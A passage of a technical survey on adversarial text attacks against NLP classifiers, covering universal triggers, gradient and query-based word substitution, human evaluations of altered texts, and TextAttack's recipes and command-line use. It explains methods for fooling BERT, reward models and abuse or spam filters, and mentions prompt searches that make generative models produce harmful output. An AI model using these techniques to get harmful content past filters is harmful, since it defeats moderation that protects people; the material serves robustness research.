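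This test of transfer is easier for the attacker than submitting one finished text, because they can keep drawing texts until one works. On Yelp, the attack from GPT-2 beat the white-box attack, probably because it had ten times as many draws. It also altered the texts more, with an average similarity score of 0.83 compared with 0.92. On AG News, the score for the transferred texts was only 0.69. Guo and colleagues found that a lower weight on similarity makes the texts transfer better.

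Some of the published examples change the sentence's meaning. One replaces "no" with "varying" in "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water". The classifier's label changes from contradiction to entailment, which may well be right for the new sentence.

GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also needs a language model with the same vocabulary as the model whose gradients it uses, so Hou and colleagues could run it only against BERT. The tokens it chooses may also change when the resulting text is tokenized again. For example, "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and seldom made an attack fail.

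### One trigger for many texts

All the attacks so far start again for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of tokens that causes errors when added to any text. If t is a text from the dataset and ỹ is the label that the attacker wants, the best trigger minimises the average loss for that label over all texts:

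trigger = argmin over s of E_t [ loss(ỹ, f(s; t)) ]

Here s; t means the trigger followed by the text. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a trigger such as "the the the" and add it to a batch of texts.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for ỹ at each trigger position, averaged over the batch.
3. Use the HotFlip estimate to list the tokens that should lower this loss most.
4. Test the listed tokens on the batch and keep the best.
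5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Testing several candidates for each position, instead of using only the one estimated to be best, greatly improved the results. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small step in vector space and rounding to the nearest token, which worked but was slower.

The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for an LSTM sentiment classifier. Adding these words to the start of positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The search excluded sentiment words such as "amazing". Longer triggers were more effective. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

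Wallace and colleagues used the gradients of two natural language inference models trained on SNLI to find an attack, then tested whether it transferred to a third model. Adding the single word "nobody" to the second sentence of each entailment pair lowered the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%.

However, adding a word like "nobody" can change the correct label. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same problem in fact-checking, where the most powerful one-word triggers were often negations, such as "not" and "nowhere", that made the target label correct. But this can't explain every result on SNLI, since "championship" isn't a negation and still lowered the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.8%.

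Wallace and colleagues trace these failures to the training data. Some words appear much more often in SNLI sentences with one label than with the others, and the models learned to rely on them. "Nobody" has the strongest association with contradiction. Triggers were much less effective on pairs whose correct label was contradiction, lowering accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Models tend to predict entailment when two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't add words from each new pair.

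A universal trigger takes a lot of work to find, but anyone can then add it to a message without access to the model or any trial queries. However, it stands out. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple rules can detect a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes", and a defender who finds one trigger can block it everywhere. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) introduced triggers that look more natural to people.

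### Gradients compared with queries

Hou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their attack, TextGrad, assigns a probability to changing each word and to each substitute suggested by a masked language model. At every step, it draws 20 real texts from these probabilities, averages their gradients, and adjusts both sets of probabilities. Without restarts, TextGrad succeeded on 90.3% of SST-2 reviews, but on only 78.3% when it also computed the gradient without drawing texts.

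These results are for BERT on SST-2. Every attack except GBDA had a fixed limit of 25% of the words, and the query-only attacks could make up to 2,000 queries per text.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | white-box | 56.1% | 278 | – |
| GBDA | white-box | 85.7% | 314 | 11.4 |
| TextGrad | white-box | 93.5% | 266 | 3.7 |
| TextFooler | score-based | 82.8% | 431 | 1.0 |
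| BERT-Attack | score-based | 86.4% | 411 | 1.7 |
| BAE | score-based | 86.6% | 287 | 1.2 |

Gradients made the best attack more successful but not faster. TextGrad's lead also depended on the dataset. On AG News, a query-only attack using Bayesian optimisation matched it against BERT, at 74.7% to 74.5%. Human readers gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's successful examples and 39.8% of BAE's, so both attacks produced real adversarial examples far less often than their success rates suggest.

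White-box access didn't clearly improve transfer either. When Hou and colleagues submitted the finished adversarial texts to a different model, TextGrad's success rate was between 50% and 65%, compared with 53% to 58% for BAE and 21% to 38% for TextFooler. TextGrad and BAE both take substitutes from a masked language model, which may matter more for transfer than the use of gradients.

Gradients can also speed up an ordinary word-substitution attack. A2T, an attack designed to be fast enough for adversarial training, ranks all the words with one backward pass instead of one query per word. In Singh and colleagues' test, it used far fewer queries than BAE but was less successful. But *WADBERT* (2026) reports that a version of A2T did more damage than TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE to a classifier that detects malicious web requests. The paper warns against comparing query counts directly,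 because A2T also gets information from gradients.

A white-box attack still needs computing power. Guo and colleagues report about 20 seconds per text for GBDA, which runs forward and backward passes through the victim model, a language model and a similarity model. The attacker does all of this computation out of the victim operator's sight. Query-only attacks leave a record on the victim's service, and *SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that the number of queries makes them hard to use in practice.

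With a large enough budget, the difference in success almost disappears. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three kinds of model that score texts instead of labelling them. Retrievers and rerankers judge how relevant a passage is to a search, and reward models judge the quality of a chatbot's answers. Every attack used the same beam search, with up to 256 candidates per step and 512 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets:

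| Victim model | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Simple typos and word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 99.7% (63) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 94.2% (122) |
| Reward model | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 93.3% (98) |

Using gradients roughly halved the number of steps needed to attack the retriever, but word swaps proposed by a masked language model were faster against the reward model. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness tests shouldn't focus mainly on HotFlip and methods derived from it, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for prompts that make generative models produce harmful output.

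## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack program counts a changed label as a success if the altered text passes its constraints. These constraints replace the human judgment in the definition of an adversarial example, but people often judge the altered text differently.

### What the constraints measure

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, by Morris and colleagues, sorts constraints by what they protect: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original characters, or the appearance of an unaltered text. It illustrates these with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical, while "Shall I compares thee" only breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but would make a reader suspicious.

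Attacks usually combine several of these tests:

- Edit distance suits misspellings but says little about meaning, since "summer's" and "winter's" differ by only four substitutions.
- The share of words changed limits how much of the text an attack can replace.
- A part-of-speech test accepts only a noun for a noun, an adjective for an adjective, and so on. It accepts "bad" for "good".
- Language-model probability measures how predictable a word is in its context. It rejects awkward words, but a wrong word can be as predictable as the right one.
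- Word-vector similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the old and new words, usually counter-fitted ones. TextFooler's minimum is 0.5, an angle of 60°, and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues requires 0.75, or 41°.
- Sentence-encoder similarity compares whole texts. A neural network turns each text into a single vector, and the test is the cosine between the two vectors.

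TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose scores correlate at 0.78 with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs. A version of BERT trained for the same task reached 0.87.

### How a reversed meaning can pass

A BERT classifier labelled the review "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and the classifier labelled the new version positive with 99.8% probability. "Just memorable" most naturally means "simply memorable", which is nearly the opposite of the original, so the change of label was reasonable.

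The edit easily passes the simple tests. It replaces one of eight words, and the original word and its replacement are both common adverbs. They are also near-synonyms in another sense, since "she had hardly sat down" and "she had just sat down" mean almost the same thing.

The edit also passed TextFooler's encoder test, and a simplified encoder shows how that can happen. Suppose the encoder just adds up the word vectors. Let every vector have length 1, let the eight original vectors be at right angles to one another, and let "just" have a cosine of 0.5 with "hardly" and 0 with the other words. The similarity of the two sentences is then:

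(7 × 1 + 0.5) / 8 ≈ 0.94

Even a completely unrelated word would leave the similarity at 7/8, or about 0.88. In a 200-word review, the similarity would be 199/200, or 0.995. Real encoders account for word order and context, so their scores differ, but texts that share nearly all their words still tend to score high.

An attack that tries hundreds of candidates tends to find the ones its constraints wrongly accepted, because a candidate that reverses the meaning is more likely to change the label than a true synonym is. The 2020 paper *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* attacks the constraints directly, treating the similarity test as another model that an edit can fool.

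*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) examined four common ways of generating substitute words and found that a large share of the substitutes were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. The usual tests of word and sentence similarity failed to remove many of them.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Morris and colleagues tested how well two prominent attacks met their stated aims. They ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR reviews, and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB reviews, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. They then drew 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset for surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected ten answers per example.

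In the main survey, workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack averaged 2.70.

Earlier researchers had often asked people how "similar" the two texts were. This wording favours the attacker because people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words. The low ratings are consistent with Alzantot and colleagues' finding that volunteers usually gave altered reviews their original label, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive.

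Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. It detected new errors in 38% of the perturbations (50% for TextFooler and 32% for the genetic attack). Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "want to knew" or "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 examples, the wrong verb form after "to" appeared twice in the originals and 123 times in the altered texts.

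In another survey, workers saw MR reviews one at a time and judged whether a computer had altered each one. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They correctly identified 57% of the reviews TextFooler had altered and mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones.

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would match human judgment. They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the cosine between the two words' vectors. Based on this comparison, they set the minimum cosine at 0.9, which allows an angle of up to 26°, compared with 60° in TextFooler. Using that minimum, they generated examples at five encoder thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the survey on 100 examples from each. On average, workers agreed that the examples generated at 0.98 kept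 their meaning.

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search but applies both thresholds and rejects any edit that adds an error flagged by LanguageTool. The table compares the two attacks against BERT. MNLI and SNLI are both natural language inference datasets, and the surveys didn't cover either one.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
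|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attacks' success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Workers also found the new MR examples harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time. Some of the surviving attacks are clearly genuine. For example, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review that recommends buying the soundtrack instead changed the classifier's label from negative to positive.

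Removing the word-vector threshold raised attack success on IMDB the most, from 13.9% to 87.1%, even though the encoder threshold of 0.98 still applied. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic above, since one bad substitute barely changes the sentence vector of a long text. Removing the encoder test instead raised success to 45.0%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0%.

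These low success rates probably understate how often a fair edit can fool BERT. A threshold based on average ratings also rejects good substitutes whose vectors lie further apart, and the attack tried only synonyms, with a greedy search. The ratings are also noisy. In the first survey, the most popular of the five answers got only about five of the ten votes on average. Still, the loss of good synonyms alone can't easily explain a drop this large, given that workers on average didn't agree that TextFooler's edits preserved meaning.

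### Why published success rates don't compare

Suppose one attack can choose from a set of edits A₁(x), and another from a larger set A₂(x) that contains all of A₁(x). Every adversarial example available to the first attack is also available to the second, so if both search exhaustively, the second will succeed at least as often. A higher success rate may therefore be due entirely to looser constraints.

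This happened with TextFooler. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate than Alzantot and colleagues had, which seemed to suggest that the newer search was better. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under each set of constraints, against BERT on MR reviews:

| Constraints | TextFooler's greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% (77 queries) | 95.0% (3,226 queries) |
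| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% (27 queries) | 12.0% (4,432 queries) |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often under both sets of constraints but took far more computation. Changing the search method moved the success rate by less than 4 percentage points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. Yoo and colleagues' benchmark of search methods is consistent with this.

Even thresholds with the same number can differ. For two vectors of length 1, distance and cosine are related by:

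distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine

A limit of "0.5" allows an angle of up to 60° if it is a minimum cosine, 41° if it is a maximum squared distance, and 29° if it is a maximum distance. A score of 0.9 from one sentence encoder also needn't mean the same as 0.9 from another. A fair comparison of two searches needs the same texts, victim model and constraints, with the constraints implemented in the same way.

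### Larger studies with people

The 2020 surveys covered two attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, covered nine, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts. They used TextAttack to attack classifiers of film and service reviews. Each participant first read a mix of five altered and five original texts, labelled the sentiment of each, and judged whether a computer had altered it. Participants then compared four more altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well each kept its meaning.

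The table shows the seven attacks already described here. The genetic attack is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues'.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
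| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Readers of BAE's and CLARE's texts did little better than guessing at the original sentiment. Yet these texts aroused less suspicion than most, and readers who saw both versions reported fewer new grammatical errors from CLARE than from any other attack. A masked language model's substitutes fit the sentence well whether or not they keep its meaning. TextFooler's texts look worse but usually keep their label, and the rate doesn't differ significantly from that of unaltered texts.

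An attack's success rate can overstate how many real adversarial examples it produces, because readers may no longer give some of the altered texts their original label. If an attack flips the classifier's label on 80% of inputs, but readers would still give the original label to only 55% of those altered texts, it has produced real adversarial examples for 44% of the inputs.

Two of the automatic measures matched readers' judgments poorly. The number of words changed had no clear relation to whether readers gave a text its original label, although heavier editing made texts less clear and more suspicious. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers comparing them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%. Readers may therefore still find mistakes in text that passes the grammar checker, as TFAdjusted's does.

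Dyrmishi and colleagues used only texts of up to 50 words and sampled evenly across the share of words changed, up to 40%. An attack that usually changes only a few words might do better in practice. Hauser and colleagues judged substitution attacks much more harshly, but they had shown crowdworkers single word pairs and short text fragments instead of whole reviews. They too found that a masked language model's top 50 or so suggestions aren't usable without an extra test of word similarity.

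How much suspicion a study measures depends heavily on the question raters are asked. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it, without alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Altered texts received a 4 or 5 in 27% of ratings, compared with 17% for originals. If every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, the figures become 71% and 61%. Either way, the gap is about 10 points, compared with the 39 points that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. The two studies also differ on whether BAE or TextFooler produces more suspicious text.

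Tonni and colleagues compared the ratings with 11 automatic scores of similarity to the original. None had a correlation stronger than 0.14 in either direction, so raising an attack's similarity threshold won't by itself make the texts look natural. They trained a separate model to predict suspicion and added it to TextFooler as a constraint. In a small test, annotators thought the constrained version looked more human in 18 of 23 pairs of texts.

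People also find it hard to write these examples themselves. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants who edited texts word by word changed the classifier's label about half the time. Their texts were about as natural as the machine-generated ones and had fewer grammatical errors than most attacks introduced. They needed an average of only 10.9 queries. Some of the awkwardness probably comes from word substitution itself, whether a person or an algorithm does it.

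### Language models as judges

Surveys are slow and expensive, so recent studies often ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same. To see whether that works, researchers compare its answers with people's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree.

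Two studies of reworded prompts that make language models state falsehoods measured how well a model's judgments of equivalence agree with people's. In *SECA* (2025), the model's verdicts matched those of two annotators 86.5% and 80.8% of the time, with kappas of 0.735 and 0.629. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two annotators judged 150 examples. The model's kappas with the two annotators were 0.680 and 0.639, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634. The model was about as reliable as another annotator, but the annotators' agreement with each other was only modest.

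The checker in *SECA* had perfect recall, but its precision was only 77% against one annotator and 68% against the other. If these figures refer to pairs judged equivalent, the checker accepted every rewrite that the annotators accepted, but one annotator rejected 23% of the rewrites it accepted and the other rejected 32%. These errors matter more than the average because an attack that searches among accepted rewrites will tend to exploit them.

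A model used to judge meaning can also be vulnerable to the attack it is judging. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether texts altered to fool BERT had kept their meaning, but their own attack, LBA, could also change GPT-4o's label when aimed at GPT-4o. A model that judges meaning well also may not predict how readers will react to a text. When Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate suspicion, it was better at detecting altered texts than at predicting which ones people would suspect.

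### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

Morris, Hauser, Dyrmishi and their colleagues hold that an edit which changes a text's true label isn't a successful attack, so the published success rates make classifiers look more fragile than they are. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that an altered text should look as if a person wrote it, because a phishing message in strange English won't deceive its target.

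Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object to the second requirement because someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and has no reason to hide the edits. They also point out that most research attacks sentiment classifiers, which few people want to evade, and relies on output probabilities that a real filter wouldn't reveal. They therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the malicious message and using few queries above making small edits and writing good prose.

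To test this view, they assembled ten datasets of abuse, spam, fake reviews, unreliable news and sensitive information. They also wrote a crude attack called ROCKET, which needs only the predicted label. It inserts spaces and stray characters, and it deletes, swaps or replaces letters. It also adds distracting words, such as "peace", which it appended 180 times against the abuse filters.

On a set of offensive tweets, ROCKET fooled BERT 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, compared with 10.4% and 78 queries for TextFooler. For two such datasets, three annotators rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it kept its abusive meaning. ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. In one example, PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer", which loses the insult because readers would not understand the word.

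TextFooler was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it needs probabilities to rank words and had only labels. ROCKET wasn't always the best attack. A version of DeepWordBug that was allowed more edits fooled the same tweet classifier 85.4% of the time. The highest success rate on either spam dataset was 6.5%. A moderator could block 180 repetitions of "peace" with a one-line rule, although an attacker could then switch to another word.

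The disagreement is over whether readers may notice the edits, which is a narrower question than the paper's title suggests. Chen and colleagues also insist that the message survive, and their annotators judged word-substitution attacks even more harshly than Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that success rates are too high when they include attacks that change the message. They also concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Tonni and colleagues counter with the examples of fake reviews and phishing emails, which have to get past a filter and then convince a person.

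The right test therefore depends on why someone is making the altered text:

| Purpose | What has to survive | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Getting abuse or crude spam past a filter | the harmful message, in readable form | people say whether they still understand it; no limit on visible edits |
| Phishing or posting fake reviews | the message and a natural appearance | people see the text alone and rate how suspicious it looks |
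| Evading a plagiarism checker | the full meaning and correct grammar | people compare it with the original, with a grammar check |
| Measuring a classifier's robustness | the correct label | people label the altered texts without seeing the originals |
| Producing extra training data | the correct label and ordinary language | people check a sample of labels; strict limits on edits |

The setting matters even within one row. Morris and colleagues observe that a sentence normal in a young child's homework could look suspicious in an academic paper. They also mention that people who download pirated documents know someone has altered the file and don't mind as long as they can read it.

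## What TextAttack provides

TextAttack is a free Python library that implements many of the attacks described so far and runs them with the same commands. Before it appeared in 2020, each attack had its own code, if the researchers had released any, and comparing two attacks often meant rebuilding one from its paper. Morris and colleagues point out that papers tend to leave out small details, which makes such comparisons hard to trust.

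TextAttack comes from QData, Yanjun Qi's research group at the University of Virginia. One of the library's six authors, Di Jin of MIT, also led the work on TextFooler. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code.

TextAttack 0.3.11 came out on 14 August 2026, more than two years after version 0.3.10. In April 2025 ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 72 open issues and no change to the code since July 2024. Morris and colleagues still describe the library as "alpha", meaning they are still working on its features and design.

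### From command to result

This command runs TextFooler against a BERT classifier on 100 of the short film reviews in MR:

`textattack attack --recipe textfooler --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 100`

"Recipe" is TextAttack's name for a published attack assembled from a goal function, a transformation, constraints and a search method. The program downloads the classifier, loads the matching dataset and builds the four parts. It then attacks one review at a time, in steps that TextAttack's source code lays out:

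1. The program stores the review in an object called AttackedText.
2. The goal function queries the classifier. If the label is already wrong, the program records the review as "skipped" and goes on to the next one.
3. Otherwise, the search method finds the words that it may edit and makes a copy of the review without each one. The goal function queries the classifier with these copies and returns their scores, which the search method uses to rank the words.
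4. For the top-ranked word, the transformation produces up to 50 versions of the review, each with a different substitute.
5. The program applies the constraints to these versions one after another and discards those that fail.
6. The goal function scores the remaining versions, and the search method keeps the best one if it improves on the current text. Steps 4 to 6 then repeat for the next word.
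7. When the label changes or the words run out, the program records a "successful" or "failed" attack.

The search method receives only the texts that pass the constraints and their scores, so a user can change the constraints or the victim model without rewriting the search. Some combinations of components don't work, and TextAttack checks for them before it starts an attack. Word importance ranking, for example, suits attacks that replace or delete words. This is probably why the recipe for CLARE, which also inserts and merges words, uses a plain greedy search.

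The original TextFooler drops function words only after ranking them. TextAttack drops them before the ranking in step 3, which saves one query per function word. This change came in version 0.3.7, according to *Releases*, the project's list of changes, so query counts from older versions may be higher.

Morris and colleagues designed AttackedText to keep the full text together with its list of words. Many earlier programs split the text into tokens, threw the original away and edited the tokens, which could turn "aren't" into "aren'too". In AttackedText, replacing a word creates a new object with the punctuation and capital letters in place and leaves the old one unchanged.

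Some tasks have two inputs, such as the premise (the first sentence) and hypothesis (the second) in natural language inference. AttackedText joins the two into a single string for the attack, and a constraint prevents edits to the premise.

TextAttack also saves time by caching the model's output for each text and whether the text passed the constraints, so it doesn't repeat the work when a search returns to the same text. Caching alone made Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm five times as fast, presumably because a genetic search copies its best text into every generation and often builds the same child twice. TextAttack doesn't cache the output of random transformations, such as random typos, because they should give a different result each time.

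### The TextFooler recipe, line by line

TextAttack can print any attack with all its settings. This table explains the printout for the `textfooler` recipe:

| Part | Setting | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | UntargetedClassification | any wrong label counts as success |
| Search method | GreedyWordSwapWIR, `delete` | greedy search, with words ranked by deletion |
| Transformation | WordSwapEmbedding, `max_candidates` 50 | the 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors |
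| Constraint | WordEmbeddingDistance, `min_cos_sim` 0.5 | the vectors of the old and new words have a cosine of at least 0.5 |
| Constraint | PartOfSpeech, `allow_verb_noun_swap` | same part of speech, except that nouns and verbs may replace each other |
| Constraint | UniversalSentenceEncoder, `threshold` 0.840845057, `window_size` 15 | the 15 words around the edit stay similar enough |
| Constraint | RepeatModification | no word changes twice |
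| Constraint | StopwordModification | words on a fixed list can't change |
| Constraint | InputColumnModification | the premise can't change |

TextAttack's TextFooler recipe uses a minimum word similarity of 0.5, although the TextFooler paper gives 0.7. According to comments in TextAttack's source code, the recipe follows the code Jin and colleagues released, which used 0.5.

The encoder threshold has nine decimal places because of a mistake in the original code. For two vectors at an angle of θ radians, angular similarity is:

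similarity = 1 − θ/π

Jin and colleagues' code left out the division by π. It accepted a text if 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 0.5 radians, or about 29°. TextAttack uses the correct formula, so it needs a different threshold to keep the same limit:

1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.840845

If the developers had copied the 0.5 into the correct formula, the limit would have been 90°, and almost any edit would have passed.

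The 15-word window makes the encoder test stricter for long texts. In the simplified encoder from the previous section, one unrelated substitute lowers the similarity by 1/15 in a 15-word window, compared with 1/200 in a full 200-word review. Two other settings weaken the test. Texts shorter than the window pass automatically, as did the eight-word review in which "hardly" became "just". MR reviews average about 20 words, so the encoder probably never checks many of them. The recipe also compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so several small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one.

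The list of protected words includes "not" and "never", which prevents the crudest reversals of meaning. Oddly, it also includes "empty", and it protects "been" and "being" but not "be". The list limits which words the attack may replace, but not which words it may use as replacements. For example, "just" is on the list and "hardly" isn't, so the recipe can change "hardly" to "just" but not the reverse.

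### A selection of recipes

TextAttack's documentation counts 24 recipes, up from 16 in 2020. Most of them forbid changing function words or changing the same word twice, so this table of 14 recipes leaves out those two rules:

| Recipe | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| `textfooler` | counter-fitted neighbours | word and sentence similarity, part of speech | greedy, ranked by deletion |
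| `faster-alzantot` | counter-fitted neighbours | word similarity, language model, share of words changed | genetic |
| `a2t` | counter-fitted neighbours or masked model | word and sentence similarity, part of speech, share of words changed | greedy, ranked by gradient |
| `bae` | masked model, replacement only | sentence similarity, part of speech | greedy, ranked by deletion |
| `bert-attack` | masked model | sentence similarity, share of words changed | greedy, ranked by masking |
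| `clare` | masked model: replace, insert, merge | sentence similarity | greedy |
| `pwws` | WordNet synonyms | none | greedy, ranked as in PWWS |
| `pso` | HowNet substitutes | none | particle swarm |
| `leap` | WordNet synonyms | share of words changed | adaptive particle swarm |
| `hotflip` | gradient-based word swap | word similarity, part of speech, at most two words | beam search |
| `deepwordbug` | random character edits | edit distance of at most 30 | greedy, ranked by masking |
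| `textbugger` | character edits and near-synonyms | sentence similarity | greedy, ranked by masking |
| `pruthi` | typos | one word, minimum word length | greedy |
| `bad-characters` | look-alikes, invisible characters, reorderings or deletions | number of edits | differential evolution |

The two newest recipes, `leap` and `bad-characters`, were added to the library after June 2025. `leap` implements a 2023 method that modifies particle swarm search by adjusting the weight ω during the search and adding Lévy flights, which are random movements that mix many short steps with an occasional long jump. The jumps are meant to move particles away from a group of similar texts that has stopped improving.

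`bad-characters` implements Boucher and colleagues' invisible edits. Its search method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidate edits and creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. By default, TextAttack allows one edit per text and runs for ten generations with a population of 32. The user chooses one of the four types of edit. Unlike the other recipes, `bad-characters` isn't restricted to a single task and can attack classifiers, translation models and models that pick out names. By default, it also attacks texts for which the model already gives the desired output, so its success rate may include texts that needed no edit.

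Several recipes leave out part of the original attack. `bae` only replaces words, although BAE outperformed TextFooler because it also inserted them. `hotflip` covers only HotFlip's attack on words, which was much weaker than its attack on characters, and `pwws` doesn't swap names as PWWS did. `seq2sick`, an attack on models that generate text, uses a greedy search instead of gradients.

The current version of `bert-attack` considers 8 candidates for each token instead of the paper's 48, to keep the running time manageable. The difference is largest for words that BERT splits into fragments, because the attack combines the candidates for each fragment. A word split into three fragments has 48³ = 110,592 combinations with the paper's setting and 8³ = 512 with TextAttack's.

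### Reproducing the published results

Morris and colleagues ran five attacks in TextAttack and compared the results with those in the original papers. They used 1,000 random texts from each dataset, except for IMDB, where they used 100 because some attacks would have taken more than four days. The table shows a selection, with the share of words changed in brackets where the papers give it:

| Attack | Victim | Dataset | Original paper | TextAttack |
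|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT | MR | 86.7% (16.7%) | 88.7% (18.7%) |
| TextFooler | BERT | AG News | 86.7% (22.0%) | 79.5% (23.5%) |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 85.0% (6.1%) | 100.0% (7.2%) |
| TextFooler | BERT | SNLI | 95.5% (18.5%) | 96.3% (7.2%) |
| Particle swarm | BERT | SST-2 | 91.2% (8.2%) | 91.3% (12.9%) |
| Particle swarm | BERT | SNLI | 78.9% (11.7%) | 91.8% (6.2%) |
| BAE | BERT | MR | 48.3% | 61.5% (15.2%) |
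| BAE | LSTM | IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% (2.6%) |
| Genetic | LSTM | IMDB | 97.0% (14.7%) | 73.0% (4.0%) |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM | AG News | 72.5% | 83.4% (19.4%) |

Some of these results are close to the originals and others are far off. Morris and colleagues give three reasons for the differences:

- For the genetic attack, they ran the faster version, whose language model places stricter limits on substitutes. They expected a lower success rate.
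- For BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan had trained their LSTMs with counter-fitted vectors, while TextAttack's LSTMs use ordinary GloVe vectors and are less robust to synonyms. They expected a higher success rate.
- For the particle swarm, the original attack had a separate list of HowNet substitutes for each of three datasets. TextAttack has to work on any dataset, so it merges the lists, which gives the attack more substitutes to choose from.

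These reasons don't fully explain the differences. TextFooler's gap of 2 percentage points on MR could easily be due to chance, since two samples of this size often differ by that much. The gap of 7.2 points on AG News is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that TextAttack's BERT classifier isn't the one Jin and colleagues attacked. Different classifiers could also explain the result on IMDB, where TextFooler never failed in TextAttack.

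The LSTMs' vectors also can't explain why BAE did better against BERT. The printed recipe suggests another cause. Its minimum sentence similarity is 0.936338023, which equals 1 − 0.2/π. This looks like the correction for the missing π again, applied to an original threshold of 0.8. But the recipe uses the number as a cosine similarity, which allows an angle of about 21°, instead of an angular similarity, which would allow about 11°. If this is a mistake, it loosened the constraint and probably raised the success rate.

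The perturbation rates on SNLI are probably lower because the words are counted differently. AttackedText joins the premise and the hypothesis, so one changed word is a smaller share of the combined text than of the hypothesis alone.

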